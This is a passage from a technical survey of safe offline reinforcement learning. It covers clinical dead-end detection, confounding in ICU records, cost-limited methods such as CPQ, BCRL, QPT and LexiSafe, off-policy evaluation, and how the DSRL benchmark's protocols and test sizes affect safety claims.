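*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extended the method by learning the whole distribution of outcomes and averaging over the worst share α of it, which gives a more cautious estimate. On 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, the extended method gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average than the original. It also ranked patients by risk more accurately, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.66 for the original, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

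The better ranking probably comes from the training rather than the worst-case average. Each stay ends with a return of either −1 or 0, so the probability of death q determines the whole distribution. The average over the worst share α of outcomes is −min(1, q/α). With α = 0.1, a 4% risk becomes −0.4 and any risk above 10% becomes −1. This moves the warning threshold but can't put patients in a better order. Adding the pessimism penalty of conservative Q-learning to the original method raised its score to 0.77, and learning the distribution without the penalty also gave 0.77.

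The worst-case average also doesn't account for small counts. If ten patients received a treatment and all survived, the fitted distribution puts all its weight on survival, so the average over its worst 10% is the same as the overall average. Measuring the uncertainty that comes from having only ten patients requires an interval, because the worst-case average measures only how much outcomes vary.

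Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, show how much small counts matter in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark built from MIMIC-III. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations appear more than 20 times in the records. The outcomes of the other 15,587 are assumed. By default, a rare treatment is assumed to work like the average of the common ones in the same state, but the software also has an option to treat every rare treatment as fatal.

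| Policy | Survival if rare treatments are average | Survival if rare treatments are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| the clinicians | 78.2% | 41.6% |
| treatment chosen at random | 78.0% | 0.8% |

Under the default rule, random treatment looks as good as the doctors' decisions. The fatal rule gives a lower limit on survival that holds whatever effect the rare treatments have. The default rule gives an upper limit only if rare treatments are no better than common ones. Without that assumption, Alif and colleagues could establish which of two policies was better in only 6.6% of the comparisons that involved rare treatments.

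Even these limits assume that the common treatments' probabilities are known exactly. In simulations by Alif and colleagues, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when they used the true probabilities, but about one in ten was wrong when they estimated those probabilities from records. Such errors aren't surprising, because with 21 records and δ = 0.001 the margin of error is 0.43.

### Causes that nobody recorded

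More records reduce the margin of error, but they don't remove the bias that arises when doctors choose treatments for reasons missing from the log. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half are frail, which the doctors can see at the bedside. A high dose reduces deaths in both groups, and doctors give it mainly to the frail.

| | Deaths with a low dose | Deaths with a high dose |
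|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 45 of 50 (90%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| Other patients | 72 of 450 (16%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All patients, as recorded | 117 of 500 (23%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |

The recorded death rate is more than twice as high with the high dose, so a learner would advise against the better treatment. With 500 records per dose, the intervals are roughly 15% to 32% and 46% to 64%, which don't overlap. A larger log would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Fatemi and colleagues leave this confounding to later work, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments. *medR* (2026) describes a related problem with using death as the only signal, which is that a robust patient may survive poor treatment while a very sick one may die despite excellent care. It recommends rewarding signs that the patient is stabilising, although the doctors' unrecorded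 reasons would still confound the results.

End-of-life care is a particularly serious case. When doctors and families decide to stop trying to cure a patient, vasopressor doses fall while the patient's condition worsens, and the records don't label the decision. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites research in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed a withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%.

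They tested whether models learn this pattern by raising the recorded level of lactate, a blood marker of shock, and leaving everything else unchanged. Guidelines recommend more intensive treatment as lactate rises. A model trained to imitate doctors reduced its combined dose of fluid and vasopressors by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. A second model, trained with conservative Q-learning and without earlier treatments as input, raised the dose by about 10%. The imitator scored better on the standard measures, with a much smaller prediction error and a slightly higher estimated value.

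Ren and Liao attribute the imitator's behaviour to end-of-life care, which is plausible but hard to confirm without labels. They also trained the second model to weight steps where the doctors gave an active dose 21 times as heavily in imitation, which may by itself explain why its doses didn't fall. Still, the test is easy to run, needs no patients, and can reveal a dangerous response in a model with a good average score.

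The same decisions affect the search for dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues count the last record of a patient who died as a death, even if staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from nearly everyone in some state, nearly every record from that state ends in death, and the learner will classify the state as a dead end even if continued treatment would have saved some of these patients. A hospital could reduce this error by recording the time of each such decision and treating it like a human override. The log would then correctly contain no outcome for continued treatment after that point, because nobody observed one.

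## When the rule is a limit on total cost

Every stop wears a car's brake pads a little, and the only way to prevent all wear is to leave the car parked. A rule forbidding this kind of cost would be useless, so engineers limit its total.

### An average over whole runs

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action has a cost c, zero or positive, as well as a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

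E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

where cₜ is the cost at step t and κ is the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a single run can exceed it.

A limit on total cost suits costs that add up over many runs, such as wear, fuel use and delays. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) used the torque that simulated robots applied to their joints as the cost, because less torque makes motors last longer. Someone who maintains 500 such robots cares about average wear, so one run at twice the limit is acceptable if another run has zero cost.

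A limit on average damage can still allow rare disasters. Suppose a delivery robot may cause an average of at most 10 units of damage per trip. One policy scrapes the walls and causes 9 units on every trip. Another causes no damage on 99% of trips, but on the other 1% it falls down a staircase and causes 900 units. Both average 9 units, so both comply. Twenty test trips with the second policy would show no damage about 82% of the time.

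Discounting also weakens the limit. At γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted total, so a policy can stay within the limit by postponing costs.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method is the standard approach mentioned earlier, in which the learner maximises reward minus a weight times cost. The weight acts as a price λ, and after each round the learner updates it:

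λ ← max{0, λ + η · (estimated cost − κ)}

where η is a small step size.

For example, suppose driving fast earns 10 and causes 8 units of wear, driving slowly earns 6 and causes 2, and the limit is 5 units. The two styles score equally when the penalty per unit of wear is 2/3. Below that, the learner drives fast and exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Above it, the learner drives slowly and the penalty falls again. The best policy drives fast half the time, which earns 8 and causes exactly 5 units of wear on average, but a learner that always picks the higher-scoring style keeps switching between the two.

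An online agent can measure its true cost and use it to adjust the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost. An offline learner has only an estimate. If it estimates the wear from fast driving at 4, the multiplier falls to zero and the car drives fast, at a true cost of 8. If it estimates the wear from slow driving at 6, neither style seems to meet the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising until reward no longer affects the policy. An error in the reward value does less damage here. Valuing fast driving at 12 raises the multiplier at which the two styles score equally from 2/3 to 1, but doesn't change the mixture that meets the limit.

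In a larger problem, the errors compound because a new weight on cost can lead the policy to actions the data covers poorly, and the extrapolated reward and cost of those actions then influence the next policy and the next weight. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to biased cost estimates. They also point out that the limit must stay fixed during training, so changing it requires retraining.

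Offline learners usually also have to stay close to the log, which can conflict with the limit on total cost. Half of the log that Xu and colleagues used came from an unsafe policy, so imitating it closely meant exceeding the limit. One of their comparison methods gave each restriction its own penalty weight. As the two weights rose in turn, the reward had less and less influence.

### Giving disallowed actions a value of zero

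Constraints Penalized Q-learning, or CPQ, is the alternative that Xu and colleagues propose. It removes the price on cost and changes the reward target to

r + γ · average over a′ from π of 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ) · Q_r(s′, a′)

Here π is the current policy, Q_r its reward value and Q_c its expected future cost. The indicator is 1 if the action's Q_c is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so a disallowed action contributes nothing. A generative model of the log identifies unfamiliar actions, and training pushes their Q_c up towards 1.5 times the limit so that the indicator excludes them too.

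Xu and colleagues describe the zero assigned to disallowed actions as a pessimistic estimate, which is correct under their assumption that rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, CPQ has the same weakness as RECREG, because a disallowed action valued at zero ranks above an allowed route with a negative value. CPQ's policy maximises the same product of indicator and reward value, so it should choose the disallowed action. Replacing the zero with the lowest possible return would make the estimate pessimistic again. For a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, that return is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

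Even when rewards are positive, if every action the policy samples in a state is disallowed, the product is zero for all of them, and the training signal doesn't guide the policy towards an allowed action.

CPQ also applies the limit in every state, which is stricter than the original rule. Suppose the limit is 5 and half of all runs pass through a state from which the lowest possible future cost is 6. The average total cost across runs may still be well below 5, but CPQ disallows every action in that state.

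Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, using logs of two million transitions, and it earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods while meeting the cost limit. It did worse on the wider DSRL benchmark. In the MetaDrive driving tasks, it incurred almost no cost but its average reward was slightly below zero, and on one button-pressing task its cost was 12.5 times the limit. Xu and colleagues warn that raising the cost of unfamiliar actions also raises it for familiar ones nearby, which may explain why the cars in MetaDrive hardly drive.

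### Carrying the budget in the state

A driver who knows how much of the allowance is left can decide without a price. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, add the remaining budget b to the state. Their method, BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability), first learns the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve, V_C(s) from a state and Q_C(s, a) after an action. It then permits an action when

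Q_C(s, a) ≤ b

If the remaining budget is at least V_C(s), at least one action satisfies the limit, namely the action with the lowest cost value. The cost values don't depend on the reward or on the policy that the learner is improving, so the feedback that causes problems in the Lagrangian method cannot occur.

When outcomes are certain, the budget after a step with cost c is

b′ = (b − c)/γ

If the budget is 5 and γ = 0.9, a cost of 2 leaves a budget of (5 − 2)/0.9 ≈ 3.33 from the next step onward. We divide by 0.9 because a unit of cost one step later counts as only 0.9 of a unit now.

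This rule enforces the limit. Rearranging the update gives c = b − γb′. In the discounted sum of these costs along a run, every budget cancels except the first and the last, so the discounted total cost is the starting budget minus the discounted final one. A permitted action always leaves enough budget for the lowest-cost continuation, so the final budget can't be negative and the total can't exceed the starting budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also prove that every deterministic policy that meets the limit takes only permitted actions, so the rule excludes none of these policies.

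The update also shows how loose a discounted limit can be. After ten steps without cost, a budget of 5 grows to 5/0.9¹⁰, or about 14.3, and the agent may incur that much cost in a single step.

### Bad luck enlarges the allowance

This rule can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 5, and an action costs 0.85 and leads with equal probability to a state whose minimal expected cost is 1 or to one whose minimal expected cost is 6. The action's own minimal expected cost is 0.85 + 0.9 · 3.5 = 4, so it is permitted. The simple update then leaves a budget of 4.61 in either state. This is enough in the first state, but no action passes the test in the second because every action there has an expected cost of at least 6.

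Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update:

b′ = V_C(s′) + (b − Q_C(s, a))/γ

The new budget is the amount the next state requires plus the slack left over from the previous step. The slack is 5 − 4 = 1, which becomes 1.11 when divided by 0.9. The new budget is therefore 2.11 after good luck and 7.11 after bad luck. Both cover the amount required, so a permitted action always exists.

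The limit now holds only on average. If the policy uses its full allowance, a lucky run costs 0.85 + 0.9 · 2.11 = 2.75 and an unlucky one costs 0.85 + 0.9 · 7.11 = 7.25. The mean is 5, which meets the limit, but half the runs exceed it by 45%. Further unlucky outcomes raise the allowance again.

The general proof uses the same arithmetic. If the expected cost from each next state is at most its budget, the expected cost from the current state is at most c plus γ times the average new budget. Substituting the update makes this bound Q_C + (b − Q_C) = b. Starting budgets are set in the same way. If runs start equally often in states that need 2 or 4 units, and the limit is 5, their budgets are 4 and 6.

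This version can exclude policies that meet the limit, because it gives every possible next state the same slack. It might be better to give 2.22 to the state where extra cost brings much more reward and nothing to the other. In a small grid world with random movement, Brahmanage and Kumar compared the budget rule's solution with the exact optimum. Both met the limit. The budget rule earned slightly less reward, but the difference shrank as movement became more predictable.

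### Learning the budget rule from a log

BCRL uses IQL twice. The first pass learns the cost values, with the expectile loss reversed so that V_C approaches the lowest Q_C among the logged actions. The second pass learns reward values and a policy that take the budget as an extra input. The log contains no budgets, so for each logged transition BCRL draws a random budget between Q_C(s, a) and the largest possible cost, then computes the next budget with the update.

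An action that needs 6 units therefore never appears in training with a budget of 3. A policy that imitates the training data at that budget will tend to choose lower-cost actions. Every transition is still useful at some budget, and one trained policy works for any limit. However, nothing checks Q_C when the policy acts, so the policy avoids over-budget actions only as reliably as it imitates the training data.

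The tests also depart from the theorem. At each step, the program works out the budget from the cost actually spent:

b = (unspent cost / steps left) · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), with n the number of steps left

This spreads the remaining allowed cost evenly over the rest of the episode. With a limit of 10, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the budget starts at 1.0. If the agent has incurred a cost of 8 by halfway, the budget falls to 0.40. Costs incurred through bad luck therefore reduce the budget for later steps. This is closer to what most people would expect of a budget, but the theorem doesn't cover it. An agent that has exceeded the limit gets a negative budget, which never occurs in training.

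### Thirty-eight benchmark tasks

BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, and on 16 of them it had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average cost divided by the limit. BCQ-Lagrangian combines a penalty on cost with the generative model of Fujimoto and colleagues, and CAPS switches between several policies according to how much of the cost limit remains.

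| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCRL clearly controls cost better than the first two methods, but its advantage over CAPS is small except in MetaDrive. Individual episodes could still go well over the cost limit. On one button-pressing task, the average cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, which is possible only if some episodes far exceeded the limit.

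Brahmanage and Kumar used the simple update for MetaDrive, whose dynamics are deterministic, and the stochastic one elsewhere. When they ran both versions everywhere, each stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks. The stochastic correction matters to the proof, but these policies don't seem to have needed it to stay within the limit. The budget computed during each run may well matter more.

The results depend on how well the method estimates cost. Brahmanage and Kumar describe the effect of stopping the training of the cost values early as minor, but it was minor on only four of the six tasks they tested. On the other two, where a car drives in a circle, cost rose from about half the limit with full training to 2.8 and 2.5 times the limit with a fifth of the training.

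The choice of expectile also matters. A lower expectile gives lower cost estimates, which permit more actions, so one would expect the policy's actual cost to rise. This happened on the hopping robot, where lowering the expectile from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the cost from 0.21 to 1.19 times the limit. But on a task with a rolling ball, the same change lowered the cost from 3.79 to 0.07 times the limit. An engineer who can't test the policy would have no obvious way to choose the expectile.

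### Ships in the Singapore Strait

The most realistic test used about two years of position reports from tankers and cargo ships in a crowded part of the Singapore Strait. The log has about 125,000 trajectories and 14 million transitions, ten seconds apart. The learner's input is the recent movements of its own ship and the ten nearest others, and its action is a change in position and heading. It receives a reward of 100 for coming within 200 metres of its destination, and each step within 555 metres of another vessel adds 1 to the total cost.

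Brahmanage and Kumar tested the policies in simulation on the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with the other ships replaying their recorded paths.

| | Share of time in close quarters | Reached the destination | Average distance from the captain's route | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captains | 30% | 100% | – | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m | 5.7 m/s |
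| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m | 21.4 m/s |

The three other methods spent less time close to other ships, but they reached the destination less often. CCAC, which like BCRL adapts to different budgets, never arrived and averaged about 42 knots, a speed no loaded tanker can reach. BCRL has the most useful combination of results, though its gain over the captains is modest and 12% of its voyages failed. The other ships only replay recordings, so they never give way or react to a strange manoeuvre. Being close to another ship is also only a rough sign of risk and doesn't imply that a collision was near.

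### Fixed weights and fixed priorities

Two other methods from 2026 change how the cost penalty is weighted without adopting the budget rule. QPT, the penalised transformer of Hu and colleagues, is a sequence model that imitates the logged behaviour. Its inputs include the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. Training adds a bonus for high reward values and a penalty for high cost values. The weights on both are fixed, which avoids the errors that can arise when the weight on cost is adjusted during training. To act, QPT generates several candidate actions, rejects those whose estimated cost exceeds the allowance, and takes the remaining one with the highest reward value.

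On the hopping robot, the reward bonus alone gave a reward of 0.85 and a total cost of 0.99 times the limit. The cost penalty alone gave a reward of 0.15 and a cost of 0.22 times the limit. With both terms and the choice among candidates, the method reached a reward of 0.88 at a cost of 0.45 times the limit.

QPT was within the limit on all 38 tasks. But for each task, Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit in evaluation. This favours configurations that passed by luck, and several of the reported costs are 0.98 or 0.99. Their theory assumes nearly deterministic dynamics. They also train two cost estimates and use the lower one in the target. Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided this because it underestimates cost.

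*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prioritizes reducing cost over raising reward. Each training step adjusts the policy first to reduce cost, then to raise reward. The second adjustment includes a Lagrangian penalty to preserve the cost reduction from the first. The priority is not absolute, because the reward phase may use any policy whose expected cost is within the limit.

LexiSafe adjusts its Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost, by comparing the estimated cost with the limit. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the cost from random batches of the log, but those batches record the operators' costs rather than the learned policy's. If the operators averaged 15 and the limit is 10, the multiplier keeps rising even after the learned policy's cost has fallen to 2. If the operators averaged 8, the multiplier falls to zero however high the learned policy's cost becomes. The version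 for several costs uses learned cost values instead, which should help.

That version can rank crashes above speeding. In one MetaDrive task, training reduced the crash cost first, then the speed cost, and then raised the reward while keeping both costs within their limits. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained plain IQL on a weighted sum of reward and costs. They tried crash weights from 10 to 5,000, and none gave a satisfactory policy.

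### Hard constraints or cost limits

The robot on the staircase is the best argument for hard constraints, and the stochastic budget rule even allows more cost in a run that has already gone badly. The same person may also be harmed each time. The limit itself is hard to justify too, because nobody can derive an acceptable number of collisions per thousand trips the way they can derive a stopping distance from physics.

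The best argument for cost limits is that many costs, such as a motor's torque or a ship's fuel use, are never zero. In the congested scenarios, experienced captains spent 30% of their time within 555 metres of another vessel, so a rule against ever coming that close would exclude most of what they did. Supporters of hard constraints also need averages when outcomes are random. For example, allowing a 1% chance of a collision per trip is the same as limiting the average undiscounted cost per trip to 0.01, if the first collision costs 1 and later ones cost nothing.

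Supporters of cost limits also argue that hard constraints sacrifice reward. Yang and colleagues say FISOR's policies are often overly conservative, and Hu and colleagues make a similar complaint. In Hu and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 10 on every task, FISOR's average reward in the three groups of tasks was 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, compared with 0.42, 0.62 and 0.71 for QPT. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FISOR, which is designed to avoid all violations and gets no benefit from being allowed a cost of 10. If each unit of cost were a collision, few people would accept several more for the extra reward. However, FISOR exceeded even this limit on five of the 38 tasks, and on two of them its cost was more than ten times the limit.

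A limit on total cost is appropriate if two small harms are about as bad as one twice the size, and if the people affected can accept a limit that holds only on average. If a single occurrence is intolerable, the rule should be a hard constraint, or at least a very low limit on the probability of an occurrence in each run.

Many machines need both kinds of rule, and combining them takes some care. For several costs, Brahmanage and Kumar keep a separate budget for each and permit the actions that pass every test. This can leave no action at all. Suppose a van has 5 units left for fuel and 5 for delay. The motorway costs 6 in fuel and 1 in delay, and the back road costs 1 in fuel and 6 in delay. Each budget covers the cheapest route for its own cost, so the state counts as safe, but neither road passes both tests. (Tossing a coin between the two would meet both limits on average.)

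A car that must not crash and should limit brake wear does better to apply the crash rule first. The program finds the set of safe actions, then computes the least brake wear possible using only those actions. If that amount is within the wear budget, some action satisfies both rules. If an estimate is wrong and the budget runs out as the car approaches a wall, the car still brakes, because avoiding a crash takes priority over limiting wear.

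## Testing a learned policy for safety

Every method so far relies on learned estimates or an engineer's assumptions, and either can be wrong without any sign of it during training. Engineers therefore have to test the policy before deploying it. Some tests need only logged data, ideally data held out of training.

### Estimating cost from the log

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from records of a different one. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, needed it to check whether a policy met its cost limits, and introduced a simple method called fitted Q evaluation. For each logged transition with cost c, the regression target is

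c + γ · Q_c(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take in the next state. The program repeats the regression with the updated Q_c until the values settle, then averages Q_c(s, π(s)) over the starting states. The result is an estimate of the policy's expected total cost. The same procedure with rewards in place of costs estimates its reward.

Importance weighting is an older method that needs no value function. It weights each logged run by the probability that the new policy would have chosen all the actions in the run, divided by the probability that the operators would have. The weighted average cost is correct on average, but it can vary greatly from one log to the next. Suppose each run has ten decisions, and at each one the new policy always takes an action that the operators took half the time. Only about one run in 1,024 would match the new policy throughout,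 so the estimate from a log of 5,000 runs would depend entirely on about five of them.

Le and colleagues compared fitted Q evaluation with three methods based on importance weights. It was about as accurate as the best of them on Frozen Lake and clearly better in a car-racing game with images as input. The Frozen Lake log was favourable because it must have contained several hundred falls, and few industrial logs have that many violations. It had 5,000 runs, and the limit of 0.1 falls per run was about 75% of the behaviour policy's rate.

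Both methods need a log that includes the actions the new policy would take in the states it reaches. If the policy accelerates at (6, 3) and no driver ever did, no logged run through that state matches the policy, so importance weighting has no usable data there. Fitted Q evaluation still returns an estimate. Braking and coasting at (6, 3) lead to no crash, so a network that extrapolates linearly also assigns accelerating a cost of zero.

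Le and colleagues prove an error bound for their method, but the proof assumes that the log covers every state that any sequence of policies could reach. The bound grows with the square root of their coverage coefficient and with 1/(1 − γ)^1.5. With γ = 0.99, a coefficient of 20 and a fitting error of 0.01, the bound is about 45 units of cost, which is too large to help check a limit of 10.

### Why the estimate is often too low

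A cost estimate from a log with no violations is no evidence that a policy is safe. Every cost in such a log is zero, so importance weighting estimates zero cost for every policy, and so does fitted Q evaluation once it has fitted the data.

A log with only a few violations may have too few records of an unsafe action to show that it is unsafe. If an action causes a crash 5% of the time and the log has 20 records of it, there is a 36% chance that none of them is a crash. In that case, a policy that always takes this action looks perfectly safe.

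Learning makes this worse because it selects actions with low estimated costs. If ten actions each carry the 5% risk and have 20 records, there is a 99% chance that at least one has no unsafe outcomes in its records, and the learned policy will favor that action. The same selection effect that inflates estimated rewards in the ordinary target lowers estimated costs here.

In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that a small error in a cost value can put a policy on the wrong side of the limit. More recent work treats such errors as an open problem. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) identify biased cost estimates as a cause of violations and learn a distribution of future costs to stabilise the estimates. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement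 Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation "highly unstable" and presents an algorithm that avoids it.

Off-policy evaluation is better for rejecting policies than for approving them. If the estimated cost is high and the log covers the policy, the engineer can drop the policy without running it, but a low estimate only justifies further tests.

### A guarantee for the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) give a statistical guarantee that applies to the data the policy learns from and needs neither a cost function nor a test run. They assume that a person can say which of two short clips looks safer, and can occasionally judge whether a whole run exceeded its cost limit.

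The program learns a safety value for each state from the comparisons and scores every run by the average value of its states. A person then labels 200 randomly chosen runs as over or under the limit. The program first checks the labelled runs among the top 15% by score. It then lowers the threshold step by step, repeating the check each time, and stops at the first failure. A policy learns to imitate the runs above the last threshold that passed. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of approving a selection in which more than 25% of the runs are over the limit.

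About 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the top 15%. The first check passes if no more than four of these are over the limit. The threshold is four because, if more than 25% of runs in the top 15% were over the limit, a count that low would occur less than 10% of the time.

The procedure approved a selection on only four of 15 benchmark tasks. On the other 11, it used a cautious selection without a guarantee. The resulting policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks.

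The 10% limit on wrong approvals is a share of all attempts, including those that end without approval, so more than 10% of the approvals themselves can be wrong. On one task with a four-legged robot, fewer than 1% of attempts ended in approval, and all of those approvals were wrong. Haroon and Fleming suggest dividing the 10% by the estimated chance of approval to estimate the largest share of approvals that could be wrong. For a task with a 66% chance of approval, that share is about 15%.

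Training on mostly safe runs also doesn't ensure a safe policy. On the swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected runs were over the cost limit of 20, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59. The guarantee helps in choosing training data, but the policy still has to be tested separately.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most papers in this field test their policies on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. Keswani and colleagues still used it in November 2026. Of its 38 tasks, 21 run in Safety-Gymnasium, eight in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has shorter episodes, and nine in the MetaDrive driving simulator.

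The logs contain more than 75,000 runs. Liu and colleagues produced them by training several online safe-learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They merged the runs and discarded many that had nearly the same reward and cost as others, so that the logs would cover a wide range of both.

Violations are far more common in these logs than in a careful operator's logs. On the 15 tasks that Haroon and Fleming used, only 9% to 52% of the logged runs stayed within the limit, depending on the task.

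The benchmark's safety score is the normalised cost from earlier sections, with 1 or less counting as safe. It also puts rewards on a common scale:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the policy's average reward per episode, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task's data.

In the original protocol, each method trains three policies for each of three limits, and each policy runs for 20 episodes. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. The published score is the average over all 180 episodes.

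### Different verdicts on the same method

CDT is a sequence model that chooses actions according to how much cost is still allowed. On CarCircle, where a simulated car drives in a circle without leaving a safe area, Liu and colleagues report a safe normalised cost of 0.95 for CDT, but Zheng and colleagues report an unsafe 2.19. Zheng and colleagues used a single limit of 5, so 2.19 corresponds to an average of about 11 units of cost per episode, which would have met two of the three limits Liu and colleagues used and narrowly missed the third.

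The change of protocol alone multiplies the score by 3.4 for a policy that behaves the same whatever the limit. Plain imitation of the whole log produces such a policy. Three papers tested it on CarGoal1, in which a car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Liu and colleagues used the original limits, Haroon and Fleming used a limit of 25, and Zheng and colleagues used a limit of 10.

| Cost limit | Normalised cost | Cost per episode | Verdict |
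|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 and 80, averaged | 0.33 | about 11 | safe |
| 25 | 0.90 | 22 | safe |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | unsafe |

The policy with the highest cost per episode passed, even though one with a lower cost failed. For the same method and log, the cost also varied by a factor of two between papers. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is safer. Papers would be easier to compare if they reported the cost in its original units next to the limit.

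A policy's result at one cost limit doesn't predict its result at another. Zheng and colleagues found that training some methods with a lower limit raised their final cost. The time step also matters. Liu and colleagues note that many methods fail the circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium but stay safe in the almost identical ones in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which they attribute to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps.

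### What the average hides

A method's normalised cost, averaged over several limits, can be below 1 even when the method exceeds the strictest limit. If its costs were 15, 18 and 18 at limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs would be 1.5, 0.9 and 0.45. The average is 0.95, the same as CDT's score on CarCircle, although the method exceeds the lowest limit by 50%.

The average over episodes doesn't show how many of them exceeded the limit. Haroon and Fleming counted these episodes and, pooling all 15 tasks, put the chance that an episode exceeds the limit at 22.4% for their method and 62.7% for imitation of the whole log. Some of the 22.4% comes from the three tasks where their method failed even on average. Still, someone who reads only that the method is "safe on 12 of 15 tasks" would probably expect far fewer episodes over the limit.

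Averaging over training runs hides differences between the policies they produce. On the swimming robot, the average cost over five runs was 59, with a margin of error of 62, so some runs must have produced much safer policies than others. The average is of little use to a company, which installs only one policy.

A normalised cost of 0.00 doesn't always mean that the policy incurred no cost. With a cost limit of 5, one unit of cost in 60 episodes gives a normalised cost of about 0.003, which rounds to 0.00.

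### How many test episodes a claim needs

Suppose a policy violates the safety rule in a share p of its episodes. The chance that n independent episodes contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Episodes without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
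|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zheng and colleagues ran 60 episodes per task, so even if they saw no violations, the true rate could plausibly be nearly one episode in 20. The 60 episodes were split evenly among three separately trained policies. For any one policy, 20 episodes without a violation would leave a plausible rate of up to 13.9%.

If the policy commits one violation during testing, more episodes are needed to show that its violation rate is low. Showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence then takes about 4,740 episodes. The engineer has to choose the number of episodes before testing, because running more until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

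Choosing a policy by its test results can also make an unsafe policy look safe. A policy that crashes in 5% of its episodes has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 episodes without a crash. If an engineer tests 20 such policies for 60 episodes each, the chance that at least one finishes without a crash is 61%. The chosen policy therefore needs a new test on episodes that were not used to choose it.

### A test plan

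A new method should first be compared with a simple one. A good baseline imitates only the logged runs whose total cost is within the limit. Liu and colleagues found that this baseline met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, with average costs between 0.58 and 0.82 in the three groups. Its average rewards were modest, from 0.18 to 0.52. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, methods that selected whole runs by safety and then imitated them met the limit on 11 to 13 of the 15 tasks, compared with two to five for methods that optimise a policy. Zheng and colleagues included imitation of the whole log in their main comparison, but not this stronger baseline.

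Haroon and Fleming use a corridor to explain why selecting whole runs works so well. At every step, a traveller can take a safe or a risky action. A fifth of the logged runs come from an expert who always takes the safe one, and the other travellers take it 70% of the time. Overall, 76% of the logged actions are safe, so a policy that imitates the whole log completes ten steps safely only 6% of the time. Weighting the safe actions 20 times as heavily still gives a 21% chance over 100 steps. Imitating only the runs without any risky action gives a perfectly safe policy. (A method that gives unsafe actions a weight of exactly zero, as FISOR does, would also succeed, provided that it classifies them correctly.)

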